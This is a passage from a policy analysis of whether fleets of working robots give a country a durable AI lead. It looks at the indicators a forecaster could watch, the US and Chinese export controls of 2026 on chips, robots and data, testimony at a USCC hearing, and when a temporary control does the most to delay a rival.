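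This would be a lead in output, not in how capable the robots' software is. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI can already control a robot as well as a person controls their body. Deployment data may help a country reach that point, but their argument applies equally if simulation or language models make such control possible first. Their growth calculations also leave out resource limits, and one type of machine that is slow to build could delay everything else.

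### What would move a forecast

A forecaster could watch for the following.

- *Hours of usable robot work, by company and year.* Two or three years of such figures would replace the guesses for both the ratio and the growth rate. Robot sales are a poor substitute.

- *Failure rates as a working fleet grows.* If ten times the records cut failures at 99% reliability by four-fifths, as on the loosest peg's curve, a large fleet gives its owner a big advantage in quality. If they cut failures by a third, a better camera or gripper could easily cancel the advantage.

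- *How much local data a new site needs.* Epoch AI calls adapting to new objects and places the main bottleneck for robots and found that developers rarely demonstrate it. According to 环球网, Manifold AI's team designed, trained and launched a picking station at a logistics company within a week, and it then ran for three days without an error. If many companies can do that, a small fleet is less of a handicap.

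- *Language models' success on real robots.* Playground projects that by late 2027 the best one will finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks if the pace since September holds, but only about a quarter at the slower two-year pace. The first result would suggest that general models can replace much of the data a fleet collects.

- *The date on which each country first reaches a given score.* Someone could apply Raschka's method to American and Chinese robot policies on a fixed set of real-robot tasks. A lag that stayed above two years through several generations of policies would be strong evidence of a durable lead.

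- *Access to rivals' models and recordings.* If developers stop releasing them, spillovers fall and the time gap grows. A spillover rate of a tenth instead of a third nearly doubles it in the example.

- *The doubling time of the robot population.* A fall from six years towards one, with robots doing most of the work in the factories that make them, would be an early sign that Davidson and Hadshar's process had begun.

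## What each view implies for export controls

The United States and China already restrict trade in AI chips, robots and data, although nobody yet knows how long a lead built on deployment data would last. Some of these restrictions make more sense if such leads last, and others if the leads fade.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022, but many of the most important tools are off limits only to some Chinese chipmakers.

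In late 2025 the US government loosened its export rules on chips and began to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is a few years old but still powerful. Officials approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the licensing bureau, had pressed staff to work faster. But Kessler told Congress in July that very few chips had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

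China was also limiting imports. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company's American licence is thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

Chinese companies have been able to rent time abroad on chips they can't buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exporters will need licences to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese firms. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect after 90 days, which means mid-February 2027.

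Other American rules cover machines that collect data. A January 2025 rule bars Chinese-linked connectivity and self-driving software from new passenger cars from model year 2027, and Chinese-linked connectivity hardware from model year 2030. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" on its Covered List, which keeps new products out of the American market. The ban covers humanoids and four-legged robots, but only "new versions", according to the Associated Press's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots. Here's why* (2026). The ban isn't limited to Chinese robots, though most humanoids come from China. Beijing expressed "serious concern" in a call with American officials two days later, according to People's Daily Online's *Washington's robot ban misses the bigger picture* (2026).

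The Justice Department has restricted sales of Americans' bulk personal data to Chinese buyers since April 2025. The rule covers records such as genomes, health files and people's locations, so it wouldn't normally stop a factory from selling a log of a robot arm's movements.

China announced its own robot controls on 30 November 2026. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence for a legged robot that meets any one of several thresholds, such as a weight of 80 kg with its battery, a top speed of 20 km/h or a range of 15 km. Stan (2026), in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*, points out that this part of the rule excludes most two-legged robots. The rule also covers powerful joints, but only those designed for the controlled machines, so equally strong joints for a humanoid can be exported without a licence.

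The part on software and know-how is broader, because it covers every type of legged robot, including humanoids. The list in the ministry's Announcement No. 63 includes simulators, "data collection and model training systems", and the technology behind dexterous hands, navigation and movement control. China will therefore let its companies sell most humanoids freely while controlling some of the tools that turn the data a humanoid records into better skills.

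The commerce ministry says it is imposing the controls because the items have military uses in reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), and it promises to approve applications that meet its requirements. The announcement doesn't mention datasets or open-source releases. A trained policy for a humanoid might count as control technology, which needs a licence unless it is for basic research. If officials read the rule that way, Chinese robot makers could publish less, and foreign developers would learn less from them. Software for a two-armed robot on wheels appears to fall outside the rule.

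China also restricts exports of materials used in robots. Since April 2025, exporters have needed licences to ship several rare earths and the magnets made from them, which go into the motors of most humanoids. That month, Elon Musk said the rule was affecting production of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus.

### Whether chip controls miss the factories

Luong argues in *Two Loops* that American chip controls act on the digital loop of shared models and largely miss the physical loop that runs through factories. The controls limit the computing power Chinese labs can use to train the largest models, but they do little to stop factories from tuning small open-weight models on their own records. Washington could therefore be "targeting the wrong layer of the competition".

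No plausible chip control would prevent a manufacturer from training and running inspection models. An engineer with ten thousand labelled pictures can tune a small vision model in an hour or less on a gaming graphics card, and a cheap computer beside the production line can run it. These models are also the part of the physical loop least likely to produce a durable lead, because a competitor can build them just as cheaply.

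Robot policies need more computing power, but their initial training is still affordable. Nvidia reported in 2025 that the initial training of GR00T N1, its model for humanoids, took about 50,000 hours on H100 chips, which calculate about as fast as the H200. A hundred chips could do that in three weeks, and even at $5 per chip-hour it would cost only $250,000. If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, they did about 7 × 10²² operations. That is about 1/200 of the 1.5 × 10²⁵ that Luong lists for Qwen3-Max, one of Alibaba's largest models of 2025, and about 1/7,000 of the 5 × 10²⁶ listed for Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

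The computing power needed can grow much faster than the data. Waymo's driving models needed about 190 times the computing power to make the best use of ten times the data. If the same held for a model like GR00T N1, ten times the data would require 9.5 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is close to what Qwen3-Max took. Another tenfold increase in data would require about five times the computing power used for Grok 4. These are extrapolations from much smaller driving models. A developer could also keep the model the same size, and would then need only ten times the computing power for ten times the data, but would get less out of the extra records.

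Chip controls therefore do affect the physical loop in the case where a large robot fleet would give a durable lead. If robot policies stop improving after a modest amount of data, they don't need many chips, but a large fleet doesn't give much of a lead either. If they keep improving with vastly more data, as the argument for a durable Chinese lead requires, China will need a great many chips to benefit from its fleet. The exception would be a method that learns from huge amounts of data with a small model.

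Chinese robots also depend on American technology more directly. MERICS finds that their makers rely on Nvidia for both the computers inside the robots and the software used to develop them. A humanoid that has to catch a slipping box can't wait for a response from a distant data centre, so it usually runs its policy on an onboard computer. So even the modest hardware needed for deployment often comes from an American company.

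Another possible link is the use of large language models to control robots. American models led one ranking of robot control in November 2026, though they were slow and expensive on the hardest real tasks. If language models become the usual way to plan a robot's work, controls on training the largest models will affect robots as well as chatbots.

### The April hearing

In April 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which published *Two Loops*, held a hearing on China's data strategy. In the transcript, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (USCC, 2026), the commissioners in charge started from the view that data matters a great deal. Leland Miller accused Beijing of hoarding its own data while collecting America's. Chris Slevin said that access to large amounts of good data would help determine which country leads in technology.

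Most of the opening testimony was about theft and spying rather than factories. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that American companies are trying to build the most capable systems at any cost, while Chinese companies are trying to reach the most users with cheap models that are good enough. American companies that want to keep sensitive data on their own servers often use these Chinese models, which takes customers from American labs and weakens Washington's leverage as a supplier.

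Lohn also told the Commission that China hadn't bought any of the American chips it was newly allowed to buy. That changed with the August deliveries, but his explanation still matters for policy. He thinks Beijing wants customers for its own chipmakers, even if that means shortages, and fears relying on technology that Washington could cut off in a crisis.

He said little about deployment data in his testimony, but one of his warnings bears on whether such data protects its owner's lead. A thief who steals the blueprints of an advanced chipmaking machine still lacks the experience of the engineers who keep it running. As companies give their work to AI agents, they record more of that experience in a form that software can read. Hackers could then copy know-how that used to leave a company only when people did. By this reasoning, a country that records more of its factory work may improve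 its AI faster but also give rivals more to steal.

Lohn recommended better cybersecurity at AI companies, more money for the agencies that protect them and for export enforcement, and a requirement that restricted chips report their location. He also wanted Congress to require developers to prove they can protect their technology before they receive public support. Joseph Lin, who runs the cybersecurity company Twenty, disagreed with the emphasis on defence. He told the USCC hearing that China would keep spying as long as it benefited, and called for constant attacks on Chinese hackers' infrastructure. Their dispute over how to stop theft doesn't settle whether records that China gathers legally in its own factories will give it a lead, and neither set of proposals would prevent China from gathering them.

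The Commission's staff have since questioned the value of Chinese data. USCC's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) notes that the borrowing arms of Chinese local governments have listed datasets as assets and pledged them as collateral, although the datasets' value is hard to determine. A dataset on a balance sheet may therefore show only that a local government is short of cash, and give American officials no information about robots. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November, has separate chapters on China's use of data and on its efforts to control AI technology from chips to models.

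### Controls on chips and parts

The case for tighter controls on training chips is strongest if computing power and methods matter more than data. There is also some case for them if data matters more, provided large robot datasets need as many chips as Waymo's results suggest. But controls can't stop the early rounds of training. A hundred smuggled chips could repeat the initial training of GR00T N1 in three weeks, and Lohn estimates that billions of dollars' worth of chips have been smuggled. The American approvals cover far more chips, 879,000, and just 1,000 H200s could do the same training in about two days.

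Limits on chipmaking tools take effect more slowly and may last longer, because a chip factory takes years to build and the newest tools are very hard to copy. The main cost of these limits is lost sales for American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. The three countries also have to agree on the rules, or buyers will go to whichever one still sells.

Washington could instead restrict the computers that go inside robots. This would target the physical loop directly, so it should appeal to people who expect deployment data to compound. The lost sales would be small. By the highest count, Chinese makers shipped about 17,000 humanoids in 2025. If each carried a $3,000 computer, they would have needed about $50 million worth. But because the quantities are so small, a robot maker could stockpile a year's supply in one warehouse. These computers also go into medical devices, farm machines and other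 products, so it is hard to tell which buyers are building robots. And a factory robot that works in one place can get its instructions over a local network from an ordinary server nearby.

The larger risk is that a ban would help Chinese suppliers of robot computers. They need customers whose robots expose the faults in their chips and software, and a ban would send them every robot maker in the country. Someone who believes in learning by doing should expect their products to improve faster as a result. The ban would then inconvenience China for a year or two and might leave it with a supplier that could compete with Nvidia abroad.

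Limits on other components have the same drawback, and the United States has less to withhold. Japan makes many of the best precision gears for robot joints, so an American ban on gears would achieve little unless Japan joined it. China has the deeper supply chain for most other parts and could retaliate by refusing export licences for magnets. An American robot maker might then have to stop production, while its Chinese competitor only had to switch to a noisier gear. The case for these limits depends mostly on the view that production know-how gives a longer-lasting lead than data, but on that view China has more to withhold.

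### Keeping Chinese robots out

A ban on imports denies Chinese makers the data their robots would collect abroad. An American ban alone looks like a weak way to slow China's learning, because the United States installed only about 6% of the world's new factory robots in 2025. If a Chinese robot maker lost 6% of its data as a result, and its collection tripled every year, the time-gap formula gives a setback of about three weeks. The FCC justified its robot ban on other grounds, including cybersecurity and dependence on foreign supply, which don't depend on how long data leads last.

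A ban across many countries would do more. If Chinese makers would otherwise collect as much data abroad as at home, losing all the foreign data would set them back seven to eight months. That may understate the loss, because foreign homes and workplaces would add variety that more Chinese factories can't. But the makers could still sell in China, and their workplace quotas would still require robots.

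The ban also affects American developers, many of whom use Chinese robots because they are cheap. A lab with $1 million can buy 50 robots at $20,000 each but only ten at $100,000. If American robots are that much more expensive, the lab collects a fifth as much data. Labs can keep using the robots they already have, but the ban will affect them more as those robots age. An exemption for research robots that send no data to their makers would reduce some of this harm, if inspectors could check what the robots send.

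Protection could still help American robot makers by leaving them the home market, where they would collect data that might otherwise go to China. Peter Harrell of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, made the case for early action in *Testimony From Peter Harrell on Tools to Counter the CCP's Industrial Policy* (September 2026). He pointed out that Chinese connected cars went from a few per cent of new sales to 20–25% within two years in Europe and other open markets. He compared humanoids to drones, for which China built the whole supply chain a decade ago. He also argued that import controls must come with investment at home.

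If domestic robots cost more and American companies buy half as many as they would with Chinese imports available, the country collects half as much data. American makers would own a larger share of that data, but they may still learn more slowly than makers in China.

### Selling chips and paying for robots

Supporters of chip sales argue that these sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and software. A lab that has written its training code for Nvidia's chips has to rewrite and retest much of it to use Huawei's. Sales also bring in money for American research and leave Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers to learn from.

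This argument holds only if customers stay once they have better choices at home and Beijing lets them buy. The evidence for both is weak. China admitted so few H200s that Kessler's approvals made little difference for months. The news agency ANI's *US Congressional Committee accuses China* (2026) reports that a House committee thinks Beijing wants to control the "full AI stack", from chips to applications. If so, Chinese buyers will take American chips only while they are short of computing power.

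People who expect deployment leads to last have reasons both to support and to oppose selling American chips to Chinese labs. If use makes a product better, every Chinese lab that switches to Huawei chips helps Huawei improve, which is a reason to keep selling those labs American chips. But American chips would also help the labs get more out of their own deployment data. Which effect is larger depends on whether Chinese chipmakers are limited more by a lack of customers or by a lack of good tools. As long as they can sell every chip they make, a few more customers wouldn't teach them much.

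Washington could also pay for more deployment at home. Luong notes that American programmes have mostly supported the development of advanced models, and that nothing matches China's effort to turn factory work into a data asset. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy runs with 17 national laboratories. It has 14 projects on robotics and automated labs, but it is meant for science. Luong suggests that Congress consider a similar programme for manufacturing.

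A subsidy of $20,000 on each of 10,000 robots would cost $200 million. If the robots worked 20 hours a day, they would record 10 million hours in 50 days, the low end of what the brokerage GF Securities thinks practical robots will need. The hard part is finding 10,000 jobs that robots can do and that are varied enough for the data to be useful. The government could therefore pay for hours of usable work in many workplaces instead of for machines.

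According to the economic models, the case for such a subsidy is strongest if other domestic firms learn from the results. One advantage of the subsidy over the controls is that a robot doing useful work has value even if its data gives nobody a lead. Another is that the subsidy gives China no new reason to retaliate.

Finally, Luong suggests asking for reciprocity. Chinese open-weight models benefit from the improvements that developers around the world upload to American sites, while China's data law limits what foreigners can get in return. Congress could make access to those sites depend on China's openness. But many American start-ups download Chinese models and would lose out if the models moved to other sites. Chinese robot makers also already publish some useful data, and a dispute over access could lead them to stop.

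### When a delay is worth most

The effect of a temporary export control depends on whether it removes some of a rival's data or delays all of the rival's later data collection. Suppose a country's robots collect 1 unit of data in the first year, 3 in the second, 9 in the third and 27 in the fourth. One control halves collection for two years and then ends. Another delays the whole sequence by a year.

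| End of year | Total data without a control | Collection halved for two years | Everything a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 38 | 13 |

In the first case, the loss almost disappears by itself. At the rate AgiBot's main robot improved, the success rate is 0.3 points lower by the end of the fourth year. In the second case, it is 6.6 points lower, and the country stays a year behind for as long as its data keeps tripling.

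Those who think data leads last expect something like the second case, because a robot maker that falls behind also loses customers and their data. If the market can tip, a small delay at the start could decide who dominates it. The same delay matters much less later. Once data grows by only 20% a year, a country that is a year late has 17% less data than it otherwise would, which sets it back about one point. By then the leader may also have all the data it needs for its customers' jobs.

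China's policy makes the first case more likely for its humanoids. China has told state-owned companies to open their workplaces to robots, and they will probably do so even if foreign controls make the robots slightly worse. The makers would then lose some data but keep most of their customers. A control would set back the whole process only if it stopped the makers from building or running robots at all, and American measures so far don't do that.

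If data leads fade, an export control extends a lead only for a limited time and has to be renewed. Chinese open-weight language models are a few months behind the best closed ones. If a chip control doubled that lag, lifting it would let the lag shrink again. The control would also need regular updates, because smugglers find new routes and Chinese chips improve. A control that needs repeated renewal is easy to give up in negotiations. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that the November rule on overseas data centres came as Donald Trump prepared for talks with Xi Jinping.

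A lead of a few months can still justify export controls if someone uses it. Lohn estimates that Chinese models are about half a year behind American ones and expects their ability to find software flaws to follow the same pattern. Defenders can repair many of those flaws in half a year if they start at once. A half-year lead in robots that fold laundry or pack parcels has no obvious similar use, though military robots could be different.

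If a lead in data lasts, export controls are most valuable when imposed early, but that is also when governments know least about whether it will last. They would learn a great deal by waiting for two or three years of records from working fleets. But if the amount of Chinese data tripled every year, there would be 9 to 27 times as much of it by the time they decided.
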